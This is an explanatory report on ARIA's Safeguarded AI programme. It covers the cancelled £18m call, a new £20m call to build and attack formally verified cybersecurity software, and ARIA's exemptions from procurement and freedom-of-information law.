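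### The £20m cybersecurity call

Dalrymple's first idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between parts of critical infrastructure. Power grids and water systems once used dedicated wires for these connections, but many now use the internet. By the time Ammann published the revised thesis in May 2026, ARIA had widened the idea to any software component whose security protects many other systems.

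The call cites recent AI discoveries to explain its urgency. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated as high severity. Ammann argues in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, a SoTA Letters piece inviting bids, that better bug-finding helps attackers and defenders about equally. Defenders then have to install each fix without interrupting old systems, which gives attackers time to exploit the bug. A proof can rule out a whole class of bugs before anyone finds one.

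The obstacle is the amount of work verification takes. According to the call, verifying the 9,300 lines of code in the seL4 operating-system core took about 27 person-years, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. ARIA wants to know how far AI can reduce that effort on software that people would actually use.

One of its example targets is SSH, which administrators use to log in to servers remotely. A team would build and verify the part of an SSH server that handles data from people who haven't yet logged in. The proof would show that the program either processes any incoming data according to the published standard or rejects it, and that nobody gets a session without a valid login. It would assume that the encryption code and the operating system's core work correctly. An attacker could still exploit a mistake in either one, or a weakness that the specification doesn't cover.

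ARIA therefore divided the call into one track for teams that build and verify software ("Blue Teams") and another for a team that attacks it (the "Red Team").

| | Building teams | Testing team |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3–6 | 1 |
| Money for each | About £2.5m–£3.5m | About £2m–£3m |
| Length of bid | Up to 5 pages | Up to 3 pages |
| Agreement | ARIA's research grant or contract | Commercial service contract |
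| First deadline | 1 July 2026 | 1 July 2026 |

Work proceeds in eight-week cycles. A building team spends six weeks writing and verifying its software, the testing team attacks it for one week, and the builders spend the last week studying the results and choosing the next target with ARIA. The testing team can see the builders' work throughout. ARIA won't appoint the same organisation to both roles.

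The short cycles address the problem that ended the original TA2. Bidders for the £18m had to forecast how their results would develop over two years, while general-purpose AI was improving faster than ARIA had predicted. A cybersecurity team needs a detailed plan only for its first target, and can choose a harder target eight weeks later if AI has improved. This makes the quality of the team more important than its plan, and ARIA describes the team in its criteria as the main asset it is investing in. The short cycles also give programme staff more influence after the award, because they must approve each target.

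The testing budget is small for the amount of work. There is time for seven or eight cycles between September 2026 and November 2027. ARIA expects three to five building teams to be active at once, so the testers would carry out 21 to 40 tests for £2m to £3m, or about £50,000 to £140,000 each. If they fail to break a program in one week, that is only modest evidence that it is secure. The tests will probably be more useful for finding gaps in specifications, which a proof cannot reveal.

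ARIA also planned to sign these agreements within four weeks of telling the winners, instead of the six weeks the same call gives as its general aim, and said it would not negotiate its terms. Teams own the software they build but must publish their specifications and proofs. ARIA put more pressure on teams to get their software into use. If a team has taken no steps to sell or deploy its software within 12 months of the project's end, ARIA can transfer the commercial rights or require an open release. Under the standard research contract, ARIA can demand ownership of unused results only after eight years.

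### Rolling applications and unannounced winners

ARIA planned to tell the first winners by 31 July 2026 and start their projects on 1 September. In mid-November ARIA still hadn't named them on its programme page, and promised an announcement "in the coming months". The rolling call accepts bids only from building teams. This is only weak evidence that ARIA has found its testing team, because ARIA had always intended to keep only the building track open after July.

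Outsiders can also learn little from the rolling call about how the first round went. In late November ARIA was still advertising the full £20m and three to six teams, and did not say how many places remained. ARIA had announced before the first deadline that it would keep accepting bids, so the reopened call is not necessarily a sign that it received too few good ones.

In May ARIA expected to consider later bids about once a month, but it now reviews them every quarter. For the first quarterly batch, Innovate UK Business Connect lists a cut-off of 31 October and a decision on 30 November. Larger batches let ARIA compare more bids at once, but a team that finished its bid on 1 November would probably wait about four months for an answer.

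ARIA hasn't confirmed the next cut-off, but it will probably be around 31 January 2027. The first batch of bids to Scaling Trust had the same dates as Safeguarded AI's, and Innovate UK Business Connect reports that Scaling Trust's pattern repeats every three months. If Safeguarded AI follows the same pattern, a team that bids in January would hear at the end of February and could start around April. That would leave about eight months before the projects end in November 2027, enough for four cycles. In May, ARIA had said projects would last at least 10 months, so unless it extends the programme, the January batch may be too late for a project of that length.

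The £20m is also hard to fit into the programme's budget. In mid-2025 ARIA had plans for nearly £57m of the programme's £59m, including the £18m that later moved to TA1 and about £8m for the second phase of TA3. Replacing that £8m with £20m brings the total to about £68m, but ARIA still describes it as a £59m programme. ARIA may have found more money without updating the figure, or it may not intend to spend the full £20m. Three building teams at £2.5m each and a £2m testing team would cost £9.5m, which would fit within the £59m.

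### What the bidders lost

The main argument for the cancellation is that ARIA avoided paying £18m for abilities it expected general-purpose AI to provide anyway. ARIA had reserved the right to fund nobody, and funders covered by procurement law can usually abandon a competition too. If Dalrymple was right about the likely result, completing the selection would have taken more of everyone's time and delayed the new plan when only about two years of the programme remained.

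Redirecting the money took longer than stopping the competition. ARIA enlarged the tooling agreements within about seven months of the announcement and planned to start the first cybersecurity projects nine months after it. The delay did limited damage because, under the old timetable, ARIA would not have chosen the final TA3 application areas until July 2026, only two months before the cybersecurity teams were due to begin.

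Bidders bore much of the burden, especially those without Phase 1 money. ARIA had been looking for bidders for more than a year. In August 2024 it asked people to register their interest (*Request for EOI TA2*, 2024), and in June 2025 it was still seeking a founding team through a notice on a jobs website (*Phase 1*, 2025). ARIA planned to use Phase 1 to pay one or two people for three and a half months to prepare a full bid. An unfunded team that did the same work would have given up three and a half to seven person-months.

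Outside funders lost less, because their promises depended on ARIA making the award and the cancellation released them from paying. Some may still have kept money in reserve that they could have used elsewhere. Founders who had asked donors for support and researchers for letters agreeing to join may find it harder to ask again.

No bidder seems to have published an account of the cancellation, so the public version comes from the people who made the decision. In the interview, Dalrymple doesn't say how ARIA told the bidders or whether it offered them anything. Paying ten unfunded teams £50,000 each would have cost £500,000, less than 3 per cent of the £18m. It would have covered part of their work and shown future applicants that ARIA shares the cost when it changes its plans.

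ARIA could also have warned bidders earlier. Dalrymple described a year in which AI models exceeded his expectations, and much of that year had passed when ARIA opened the £18m call in June 2025. He may have needed the later models to be sure of the trend, but ARIA could have told teams that summer that rapid progress in general-purpose AI might remove the need for the award. Teams could then have decided whether a 50-page bid was still worth writing.

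The cancellation gives later applicants a reason to worry that ARIA will cancel their call too. A team that expects a 20 per cent chance of winning if the call goes ahead, but sees a 25 per cent risk of cancellation, would put its overall chance at 15 per cent. The risk matters less when a bid is five pages long and requires no outside money, as in the cybersecurity call. ARIA also warns applicants to the rolling call that it may make no awards in a given quarter, pause the call or close it early.

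## What the procurement exemption changes in speed and choice

ARIA stopped an £18m competition late in the process and then enlarged existing agreements without a new call. Public bodies without ARIA's exemption from procurement law can also abandon competitions, and that law generally doesn't apply to grants, which fund much of this programme. So the exemption probably matters most for the enlarged research contracts, and for calls in which ARIA decides between a grant and a contract after it has seen the bids.

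### Where the exemption comes from

The *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* exempted ARIA, from 25 January 2023, from the Public Contracts Regulations 2015, which then governed most large public purchases in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. It did this by adding ARIA to an existing exception for the monarch's private purchases. It made a similar change to the Scottish regulations.

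The Procurement Act 2023 replaced the 2015 regulations on 24 February 2025, according to the law firm Bevan Brittan. The Act names ARIA as an "excluded authority", alongside the Security Service, the Secret Intelligence Service and GCHQ. ARIA opened its first four Safeguarded AI calls while the 2015 regulations were in force, the last of them 13 days before the change, but it has been exempt under both regimes. The exemption applies to ARIA as an organisation, so it covers all its purchases, including office laptops as well as AI research.

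Neither Act gives a reason for the exemption, but the framework agreement between ARIA and DSIT suggests one. It calls ARIA a "flagship of the Government's agenda to cut bureaucracy" and promises it as much freedom as possible over its procedures.

The agreement contains no detailed buying rules to replace the ones that Parliament removed. ARIA must follow *Managing Public Money*, the Treasury's general rules on honest and efficient spending, and keep a strong policy on conflicts of interest. An annex lists the government standards for grants, fraud and security, but not the one for commercial work. ARIA must also have an internal audit function. The Comptroller and Auditor General can examine whether ARIA gets value for money, and can use documents held by the teams it funds to do so. Either audit could cover procurement, but the agreement doesn't require a separate independent audit of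 it. DSIT and ARIA were due to review the agreement by January 2026, so the current terms may differ.

### What other public bodies have to do

Suppose DSIT wanted to buy the attack testing in the cybersecurity call, for which ARIA offers £2m to £3m. According to *DSIT procurement policy* (2026), the department would first check whether its own staff could do the work and then whether it could use an existing contract or framework (a list of suppliers with terms agreed in advance). If neither was possible and no exception applied, it would normally have to run a competition under the Procurement Act.

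| Stage | Body covered by the Procurement Act | ARIA |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Must publish a tender notice | Advertises by choice |
| Time to bid | Usually at least 25 days if everything is online | No minimum; 28 to 98 days in the calls of 2024 and 2025 |
| Choosing | Best bid on the published criteria | Published criteria, then the balance of the portfolio |
| Losing bidders | Must receive a summary of how their bid scored and why | No feedback, under its 2026 FAQ |
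| Before signing | Must normally wait eight working days | No waiting period |
| Legal challenge | Bidders can sue under the Act | Bidders can't use the Act |
| Enlarging a contract | Strict limits | No limit in procurement law |

The waiting period, called a standstill, gives a losing bidder time to sue before DSIT signs the contract. If a bidder starts a claim and notifies DSIT in time, DSIT can't sign until the case ends or a court gives permission. Once DSIT has signed, the bidder can usually get only damages, although a court can cancel the contract in some cases.

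ARIA follows some of these steps voluntarily. It advertised TA1.1 on Find a Tender, for example, and used the site in 2025 to look for a company to manage its IT.

### Grants, purchases and research services

Procurement law applies when a public body pays for goods, services or building works. A grant supports work that the recipient wants to do, so any public funder can normally award one without following procurement law. Whether an agreement counts as a grant depends on its substance, not its title. ARIA's research contract, under which a company works at ARIA's direction and gives it rights in return, looks much more like a purchase than ARIA's standard grant does.

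Other public bodies can also buy many research services outside the normal rules. The 2015 regulations applied to a research contract only if the public body paid the full cost and was the only one to benefit. The 2023 Act exempts research and development services meant to benefit the public. The government's *Guidance* on exempted contracts, updated in October 2025, describes them as cases where the ordinary rules would be "inappropriate or unsuitable".

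A public body without ARIA's exemption could have argued that the TA1.2 and TA1.3 contracts were exempt anyway, because the teams must release their code for anyone to use, so the funder wouldn't be the only one to benefit. A rival company might have replied that the contracts were for ordinary software development, since ARIA asked for experienced software firms and a professional-grade product. The public body would probably have had the better argument for the early work, because the language the software had to implement didn't exist yet. Its argument would have weakened as the work became routine engineering.

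About £25m of the money identified in Safeguarded AI and its related seeds is in contracts, including £12.8m for the five original software contracts and £10.6m of later increases for HASH, Ink & Switch and Galois. Even if all £25m counted towards the programme's £59m budget, the exemption could affect only about 42 per cent of that budget so far. The real share is probably much smaller, because most of this work is arguably research.

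The clearest exception is the attack-testing work, for which ARIA plans to use a commercial service contract worth 3 to 5 per cent of the budget. A team that tests other people's software for a week at a time is more like a normal supplier than a research group.

The exemption also covers the goods and services ARIA buys to run itself. In 2025–26, ARIA spent £13.3m on operating costs other than staff, about 9 per cent of its total spending. It has separate *Terms and Conditions for the Supply of Services* for suppliers. ARIA sometimes buys much as a government department would. ARIA (2025) planned to arrange £450,000 of travel services through a government framework, and in June 2026 it chose a communications firm for £911,250 through an open competition. But for a £300,000 project to install a customer database, ARIA planned a "market assessment", which its list doesn't define. If that means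 comparing a few suppliers without advertising, most public bodies couldn't buy something of that size this way.

### One call for grants and contracts

The exemption also lets ARIA put universities, charities and companies through the same competition and choose the type of agreement later. In the TA1.1 notice, ARIA said it expected to use both grants and contracts. ARIA (2025) listed the form of the planning awards in the original TA2 as "Grant and/or Contract", though the call offered only grants.

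Without the exemption, a funder that might award a contract covered by procurement law would have to run that part of the competition under the Act from the start. It could follow the stricter rules for everyone, hold two competitions, or offer only grants.

Offering companies only grants would raise the risk of an unlawful subsidy. ARIA can reduce that risk by paying a company a fair price for research under a contract. Most public bodies would have to check whether procurement law applied to such a contract or whether the research exception covered it. ARIA doesn't have to, which probably saves legal work on every mixed call.

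### How long ARIA takes

ARIA's fastest timetable for a programme call was for Phase 1 of the original TA2, in April 2025. Teams had 28 days to bid, and ARIA planned to take 30 days to decide and at most 28 to sign, for a total of at most 86 days. The table compares planned and actual times, in days, for the calls with enough published dates.

| Call | Open for bids | Planned time from opening to signature | Actual time from opening to first agreement |
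|---|---|---|---|
| TA3 Phase 1 | 56 | Not available | About 133 |
| TA1.4 | 79 | 137–167, to the planned start of projects | About 163 |
| TA1.2 and TA1.3 | 57 | Up to 141 | About 155 |
| Original TA2 Phase 1 | 28 | Up to 86 | Probably 90–120 |
| Original TA2 Phase 2 | 98 | Up to 173 | Cancelled |

The Phase 1 figure is less certain than the others. ARIA planned to sign those agreements by 27 June 2025, but the two awards that were probably planning grants date from July, so it seems to have missed its target by four days to about five weeks. It signed the first full software contract about two weeks late, and the first TA1.4 agreement in late March 2025, the month it had planned. Other teams in the same calls waited longer, so these figures are for ARIA's fastest agreements.

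For the first cybersecurity call, ARIA again planned 58 days from the bid deadline to signature. It hasn't published the signing dates, so it's unclear whether ARIA has become faster.

These figures alone don't show that ARIA is faster than UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder. A fair comparison would need the corresponding dates for UKRI awards of similar size. It would also need to include the time bidders spend writing, because a four-page bid takes less work than a long application even if both competitions take five months.

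### How much time the exemption saves

The legal minimum periods that ARIA avoids would have added little or nothing to these timetables. Every call in the table was open for more than 25 days. If the Phase 1 awards had been contracts under the Procurement Act, and ARIA had published its decision on 30 May 2025, the standstill would have ended on 10 June. ARIA had given itself until 27 June to sign, so it could have done its due diligence during the standstill and still met the deadline.

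Negotiation takes longer. ARIA signed its first full software contract about ten weeks after the planned decision. Procurement law encourages other public bodies to do most of their negotiating before they choose a bidder. If a public body changes the work substantially after choosing, the losing bidders can argue that they would have won under the new terms. To avoid this, it might negotiate with several finalists and ask each for a revised bid, which could add weeks.

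The exemption also saves staff time. A body covered by the Act must prepare an assessment summary for each bidder whose full bid it assessed. If a call drew 100 bids and each summary took two hours, the summaries would take one person 200 hours, or more than five weeks. ARIA doesn't publish the number of bids it receives, so the actual saving is unknown.

Lawsuits are rarer but could cause much longer delays. Suppose a losing software company had sued during a standstill and stopped ARIA from signing for six months. The TA1.2 projects were due to last 27 months and finish by September 2027, so ARIA would have had to shorten them by more than a fifth or extend the programme. Even without a lawsuit, a funder worried about one may write longer criteria and keep more detailed records. Avoiding this extra work is probably the best argument that the exemption makes ARIA faster, although the time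 saved would hardly show in a table of dates.

Much of ARIA's speed comes from sources other than its procurement exemption. Under the ARIA Act, the agency can delegate any of its functions to an authorised member of staff, so it doesn't need a committee of outside experts to approve each award. According to the framework agreement, the Treasury had to approve only one business case for ARIA's entire first multi-year budget, and neither it nor DSIT had to clear any more. ARIA also asks for short bids and uses standard agreements. Parliament and ministers could give another funder all of these advantages without exempting it from procurement law.

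In ARIA's latest annual report, its chief executive describes a team working on Arctic observation that built a battery prototype in three months with help from Amodo Design, an engineering firm that ARIA pays to support its projects. She says this could have taken up to four years under traditional funding. The example shows the value of having engineers available when a team needs them, but it has little to do with how ARIA awards money, because another funder could also hire such a firm through a competition.

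### Choosing a portfolio and making direct awards

The exemption affects ARIA's choice of teams less than the agency's unusual selection method might suggest. A Programme Director can pass over a high-scoring bid that duplicates another and fund a weaker one that fills a gap, but any public funder can do the same with grants if it follows its own published rules. Universities lead 16 of the 22 theory projects, so most of that portfolio would probably have been possible without the exemption.

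A public body contracting under the Procurement Act has less room to build a balanced set of projects. It would have to plan for balance in advance, for example by dividing the work into separate lots or by publishing a criterion for how well a bid complements the others. It couldn't find a gap while reading the bids and then change how it scored them.

ARIA has made little use of direct awards in Safeguarded AI. The two known cases are an £85,560 contract that ARIA (2024) listed and a planned £25,000 report. Both were below the threshold for a full competition under the 2015 regulations, which was about £140,000 for central government services, so another public body could probably have made these awards directly too.

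The same is broadly true of the agency as a whole. ARIA lists 42 new awards above £25,000 for April to June 2026. It made 34 through competitions, six as direct awards and two through market assessments. The six direct awards totalled about £1m, and none was for Safeguarded AI. The two awards made through market assessments totalled £8.6m and went to companies in ARIA's programme on cheaper AI hardware.

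### Enlarging contracts

The exemption could have mattered most when ARIA enlarged its existing contracts in 2026. Under ordinary procurement law, a public body can sometimes give extra work to its current supplier, for example if changing supplier would cause serious technical problems. The extra work can usually cost no more than half the contract's original value. A contract can allow larger increases if it describes them clearly from the start, but a general power to propose a bigger budget would probably not be enough.

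| Company | Original value | Half of original value | Increase in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HASH | £818,134 | £409,067 | £5,690,528 |
| Ink & Switch | £3,202,021 | £1,601,011 | £1,713,263 |
| Galois | £177,006 | £88,503 | £3,207,125 |

All three increases exceed the usual limit. Ink & Switch's exceeds it by only about £112,000, so a covered body could have stayed within the limit by reducing the extra work slightly. HASH's increase is nearly 14 times the limit, and Galois's is 36 times. For these two, a covered body would probably have needed a new competition, unless it could show that the contracts were exempt as research or that it had legal grounds for a direct award.

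The research exception might well have applied, because HASH was studying a new use of mathematical modelling and Galois had won its first funding for a benchmark in formal verification. But a public body without ARIA's exemption would have had to defend its use of the exception if a rival sued. ARIA could decide on technical grounds alone. The programme was due to end the following year, and a new competition on the software call's timetable would have taken about five months, so the exemption may have saved that much time. However, rival companies lost the chance to compete for £8.9m of extra work.

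ARIA also enlarged its agreements with the University of Birmingham and Topos Research UK, but these are grants, so procurement law generally wouldn't have limited the increases for any funder.

### New companies and foreign teams

ARIA doesn't need the exemption to fund young companies. In 2025–26, 85 per cent of the money it awarded to companies went to small and medium-sized firms. Other public bodies can also buy from start-ups, as long as they don't set unjustified financial tests that a new company can't pass. A long tender document can deter a firm with no bid-writing staff, so ARIA's use of four-page bids probably helps young companies more than its legal status does.

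ARIA's power to fund foreign teams comes from the ARIA Act, which lets it support work outside the UK through grants, loans, investments or prizes but requires it to consider the benefit to Britain. Across the agency, 14.6 per cent of the research money awarded in 2025–26 went abroad. In Safeguarded AI's software, social and applications calls, about 47 per cent went to foreign organisations. Those calls cover a slightly different period, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the choice of field affects the share going abroad more than the exemption does, since the exemption is the same for every programme.

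The exemption may help British teams. Trade agreements often require public bodies to treat suppliers from countries such as the United States the same as British ones when a contract falls under the Procurement Act. ARIA scores each bid on its benefit to the UK and may prefer a British team to a comparable foreign one. A body covered by the Act would find that preference harder to justify for a contract, but could usually apply it to a grant.

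### Whether another funder could have cancelled the £18m award

ARIA planned to award the £18m as a single grant, so procurement law probably wouldn't have covered the competition whoever ran it.

Even if the award had been a covered contract, the Procurement Act would have let ARIA end the competition without a winner. ARIA would have needed an honest reason and would have had to publish a notice of its decision as soon as reasonably practicable. If it had cancelled only to stop a particular bidder from winning, for example, that bidder could have sued. A court would probably have accepted ARIA's reason, the rapid progress of general-purpose AI.

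A funder covered by the procurement rules would have had less freedom over how it announced the decision. Its notice would have given bidders a formal public record, but no compensation for the time they had spent on their proposals.

### What still limits ARIA

Subsidy control still applies to ARIA. Under the Subsidy Control Act 2022, a payment is normally a subsidy if a public body uses public money to give particular businesses an advantage they couldn't get on market terms, and that advantage could affect competition, investment or trade. The public body can still make the payment, but has to consider whether it serves a public purpose, is no larger than necessary and changes what the business does. Lighter rules apply to payments totalling up to £315,000 to one business over three financial years.

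TA1.1 applicants' answers about what they would do without ARIA's money could help ARIA show that a grant changed what a business did. For contracts, ARIA needs to show that it paid a fair price, and an open competition is good evidence because other companies could have offered better value. ARIA has no such evidence for HASH's extra £5.7m unless it held a competition that it didn't list. It could instead cite the contract's terms, which limit payment to actual costs and a profit of up to 10 per cent. A competitor that thinks the payment was an unlawful subsidy can ask the Competition Appeal Tribunal to review it, usually within a month of learning about the payment, so a losing bidder could have a legal route even though procurement law doesn't apply.

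Like other public bodies, ARIA also has to act lawfully, fairly and rationally. A bidder can ask a court for judicial review if, for example, ARIA ignored its own criteria or let someone with a conflict of interest take part. In both calls for the original TA2, ARIA required Programme Directors and reviewers to withdraw from decisions involving a "real or perceived conflict", and it repeated this requirement in the June 2025 call. A bidder must apply for review promptly, and within three months at most. Courts are reluctant to overrule expert judgements about science, and a bidder who wins usually gets a new decision rather than the funding.

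The ARIA Act also places the agency under the public sector equality duty, which requires it to consider how its decisions affect people with characteristics such as disability. In 2025–26 the agency set diversity targets for the people it involved while designing eight new programmes. Six programmes met the gender target and three met the geography target.

Parliament also put ARIA under the Parliamentary Ombudsman, so a bidder that believes it has been treated unfairly can complain through an MP without paying for a court case. But the Ombudsman generally can't investigate commercial transactions, so a university that lost a grant competition would probably be more likely to get its complaint investigated than a company that lost a contract.

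## What outsiders can find out without freedom of information

A bidder who suspects unfair treatment needs records, whether it goes to court or to the Ombudsman. The Freedom of Information Act 2000 gives anyone the right to ask most public bodies for such records, and the body normally has 20 working days to release them or explain which exemption applies. The Act does not cover ARIA, so outsiders rely on what it publishes, on requests to other bodies, and on separate rules about environmental information.

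### How Parliament left ARIA out of the Act

*Tribunal*, a post on the information law blog Information Rights and Wrongs, gives three ways a body can come under the Freedom of Information Act: Schedule 1 of the Act lists it, a minister designates it by order, or it is a company that the public sector wholly owns. None of these applies to ARIA. Parliament created ARIA without adding it to the schedule. In Prospect's *Uncovering the secrets of ARIA* (2025), a former government lawyer says that adding a new body is routine and concludes that the omission was deliberate, as ministers had said in advance.

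The government's main argument for exempting ARIA from the Freedom of Information Act was the agency's small size. In a March 2021 policy statement, the business department of the time (BEIS) described "a small body with minimal administrative capacity" and promised to spare it the work of answering requests. ARIA would instead publish information about its activities on its own initiative. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the Act, includes these extracts from the statement in its *Decision notice* (2022).

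The Campaign for Freedom of Information called it "extraordinary" that a body spending £800m of public funds should escape the scrutiny applied to the rest of the public sector, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya (2025). Dawn Butler, a Labour MP, raised the scandal over contracts for protective equipment during the pandemic. Kwasi Kwarteng, then Business Secretary, answered that ARIA's governance was robust and that MPs could examine its accounts. Elizabeth Denham, the Information Commissioner until 2021, called the exclusion "really harmful" because of the message it sent to officials about transparency.

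They also pointed out that American freedom of information law has always covered DARPA, whose success ministers had cited to justify ARIA's freedoms. The ICO saw an "apparent contradiction" in departing from the DARPA model on this point. The comparison works better against the argument about secrecy than against the one about workload, because DARPA belongs to the US Defense Department, which can handle requests on a scale that a new agency could not.

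Members of both Houses tabled amendments to bring ARIA under the Freedom of Information Act. The closest vote came in the Lords, probably on 14 December 2021, when peers rejected an amendment by 134 votes to 126. The ARIA bill became law on 24 February 2022.

Parliament voted without seeing the evidence behind the policy. A member of the public had asked BEIS for it in May 2021, but BEIS refused, saying that officials needed a private space to discuss live policy frankly. On 29 April 2022, two months after the bill became law, the Commissioner overruled BEIS and ordered it to release the evidence within 35 days. BEIS and the Commissioner also disagreed about what counted as evidence. BEIS counted only facts that had formally informed the decision. The Commissioner included some material that BEIS regarded as commentary, but there was little evidence even under this wider definition.

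ARIA's environmental information requests give a rough idea of the workload. ARIA numbered a request from May 2025 as 7 (ARIA, 2025) and one from March 2026 as 27 (ARIA, 2026). If the numbers follow the order of arrival, ARIA received about two requests a month. If the Freedom of Information Act brought ten times as many, ARIA would receive about 20 a month. A public body of its kind can refuse a request if finding the information would take more than 18 hours, so 20 requests would take at most 360 hours of searching. That is the work of two or three people, plus the time needed to consider exemptions.

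This would be a real burden for an agency with 86 staff, but not an unusual one for a body with its budget. By August 2025 ARIA had increased its contract with the communications firm Milltown Partners to £2.2m, enough to pay an information officer for decades. Even with such an officer, Programme Directors would still have to search their own emails and explain which details were sensitive.

Ministers could probably end the exclusion by order, without a new Act. Labour opposed the exclusion in Parliament and has governed since July 2024, but it was still in force in May 2026 and there is no sign of a proposal to end it.

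### The 2025 ruling on environmental information

The Environmental Information Regulations 2004 (EIR) give a separate right to environmental information, and Parliament did not exempt ARIA from them. Lucas Amin, a journalist at the newsletter Democracy for Sale, used them on 5 August 2024 to ask about Scoping Our Planet, a group of opportunity seeds for measuring the Earth's climate. He asked who had won, how much each team would receive, what it would deliver and how many had applied.

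ARIA accepted that the EIR applied to it but denied that this information was environmental. In October, after an internal review, it maintained its position but answered some of the questions. It said it had received 140 applications and listed the value of six awards. Amin complained to the ICO in November because he still lacked the research outputs.

The EIR cover information on a programme that is likely to affect the environment. In the ICO's guidance, "likely" means a real and significant chance, which can be below 50 per cent. The Commissioner reasoned that ARIA's money would pay for research, the research would improve climate monitoring, and better monitoring would lead people to change their behaviour and so reduce harm to the climate. Despite the number of steps, the Commissioner did not consider the final effect remote.

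After hearing this view, ARIA released the planned outputs of 11 organisations on 18 February 2025, 28 weeks after the request. It withheld some technical details of projects at the University of St Andrews and Cranfield University. ICO's *Decision notice* (2025), dated 17 March, allowed ARIA to withhold these details but found that it had missed the 20-day deadline.

To withhold the details, ARIA had to show that they were commercial, that the law protected their confidentiality, that this protection served a legitimate economic interest, and that release would harm that interest. ARIA relied on confidentiality clauses in its agreements and on statements from both applicants. The Commissioner then weighed the public interest, starting from a presumption in favour of release. The two awards totalled £856,090, which was a strong reason for openness. But ARIA had published the rest of the information,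 and rivals could have exploited the withheld details.

Amin and Wichers describe this as winning a "legal challenge" in *Dominic Cummings’ "moonshot" agency awarded £52m to US tech firms*. The regulator made the decision, and no tribunal heard the case. Either side had 28 days to appeal to the First-tier Tribunal. The Prospect commentary, published after that deadline, mentions no appeal. ARIA has since published numbered replies to requests for environmental information, so it seems to have accepted the ruling.

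Requesters have since asked for more than lists of winners. One asked how ARIA chose the oversight committee for Exploring Climate Cooling, its programme on reflecting sunlight, and how members declared conflicts of interest. Another asked for internal correspondence about approvals, and ARIA (2026) answered in February 2026.

In a third case, ARIA released copies of the programme's project proposals after an internal review. The requester believed ARIA held more, but the Commissioner found in May 2026 that it probably did not at the time of the request, according to the ICO's *Advanced Research & Invention Agency* (2026). A researcher who wanted to compare winning Safeguarded AI proposals would have no similar right to request them unless they counted as environmental information.

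### Whether Safeguarded AI records could qualify

The best candidates are TA3 projects on energy, because the EIR list energy and emissions among the factors that affect the environment. For example, a team might plan a verified controller that would let a grid operator keep fewer gas plants on standby. ARIA's award would pay for the controller, and the operator would burn less gas and cut its emissions. The link between the award and the environment would be at least as direct as the one the Commissioner accepted for Scoping Our Planet.

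ARIA could reply that TA3's first phase paid only for studies and preparation, and that it never held the second phase, in which teams would have built products. A requester would do better to ask about a project whose team aimed to deploy its work in the real world. A project in the new TA2 to protect the controls of a sewage works might also qualify, since an attack could cause a spill. The mathematics of TA1.1 and the software of TA1.2 are probably too remotely linked to the environment to qualify.

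Scores and reviewers' comments would be harder to obtain, even for an energy project. In the most relevant ruling, *United Kingdom Research & Innovation v 1) The Information Commissioner* (2026), the Upper Tribunal considered requests for the scores, feedback and submissions from UKRI's mid-term reviews of doctoral training centres, which worked in areas connected to the environment. It held that the requests fell under the Freedom of Information Act, not the EIR, because the information was about UKRI's assessment of the centres, and an assessment does not itself affect the environment in the way the EIR require.

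By the same reasoning, ARIA's score for an energy bid would be information about the competition rather than the grid. UKRI still had to deal with the request because the Freedom of Information Act covers UKRI, whereas ARIA could decline. Unlike ICO notices, Upper Tribunal rulings set precedents, so this ruling probably limits how far requesters can build on Amin's success.

### What ARIA and other bodies already make public

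ARIA publishes a good deal about its money and much less about its choices.

| Source | What outsiders can learn | What they can't learn |
|---|---|---|
| Calls for proposals | Budget, eligibility, criteria and dates | How the Programme Director weighed the criteria |
| Programme web page | Most funded teams and their projects | Amounts, and who won Phase 1 of the original TA2 |
| Quarterly award lists | Recipient, value, date, length and route for awards above £25,000 | Technical Area, names of individual recipients, losing bids |
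| Quarterly payment lists | Recipient, date and size of payments above £25,000 | Which agreement each payment belongs to |
| Annual report and accounts | Spending, staffing, governance and main changes | How particular competitions went |
| National Audit Office audit | Whether the accounts are reliable | Whether ARIA chose the best teams |
| Select committee hearings | Leaders' answers to MPs | Anything MPs don't ask about |

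The lists can be very detailed. The edition for July to September 2025 includes a £30,778 licence for ChatGPT and £27,600 for a venue. It also includes a £994,424 grant to Zeroth Research, awarded on 9 July for 15 months of work on Safeguarded AI. ARIA describes the route as "Competition" but doesn't identify which one, and the award doesn't clearly match any of the programme's published calls, so an outsider can't tell what the grant was for. It might be an early award from the planned second phase of theory.

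The annual report gives Parliament only a broad account of the programme's largest change. In its summary of 2025–26, ARIA describes "pivoting elements of our Safeguarded AI programme" to strengthen its tools and technical foundations. That passage doesn't mention the £18m or the teams that had bid for it.

As ARIA's external auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, who heads the National Audit Office, certifies to Parliament that the accounts give a fair picture and that ARIA spent the money for purposes Parliament had approved. The audit does not cover whether ARIA chose the best team for an award.

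MPs can ask broader questions. In September 2025, a select committee questioned Ilan Gur and ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, about the agency's willingness to take risks. Commons committees can also call for papers, so MPs could ask for the number of bids in each competition, which the public can't demand. Whether they do depends on how much of their limited time they give to one agency.

The Freedom of Information Act covers many of the bodies ARIA deals with. Anyone can ask a British university for its proposal to ARIA, its signed agreement or any feedback it received. The university might consult ARIA first and could withhold commercially sensitive parts, but it would have to justify doing so. Such requests work better for TA1.1, where universities lead most projects, than for the software contracts.

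ARIA's sponsor department is also subject to the Act. A senior DSIT official observed most board meetings in 2025–26, so DSIT probably received board papers, which its successor would now hold. The board doesn't see proposals, so those papers are unlikely to show why one team beat another.

Individual applicants can also use data protection law, which does apply to ARIA and gives people a right to see information about themselves. A lead researcher could probably ask for reviewers' comments on her own abilities, with the reviewers' names removed. She would have a weaker claim to comments on the project's mathematics, and companies have no such right.

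### The £52m that went to American firms

In May 2026 Democracy for Sale and the Guardian published an investigation by Amin and Wichers, based on ARIA's public records. It found that 12 firms had received £52m, or 13 per cent, of the £400m ARIA had allocated in two years. Nine were based in the United States. The other three had American headquarters and had set up British companies just before their awards. The article describes six awards in detail.

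| Firm | Award | Purpose | What the journalists found | The firm's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pillar VC | £10.9m | Fellowships for AI researchers | Its British subsidiary was a day old | None |
| Rain Neuromorphics | Nearly £9m | Energy-efficient AI | It was unclear whether the firm still traded | None |
| Fifty Years | £7m | Teaching scientists to start companies | It is an American venture capital firm | It has a 12-person British team and spends over £5m a year on UK staff |
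| Normal Computing | £6m | AI | It set up its British arm three weeks before the deal began | ARIA required a UK presence, and the firm has put about 150% of the award back into the UK |
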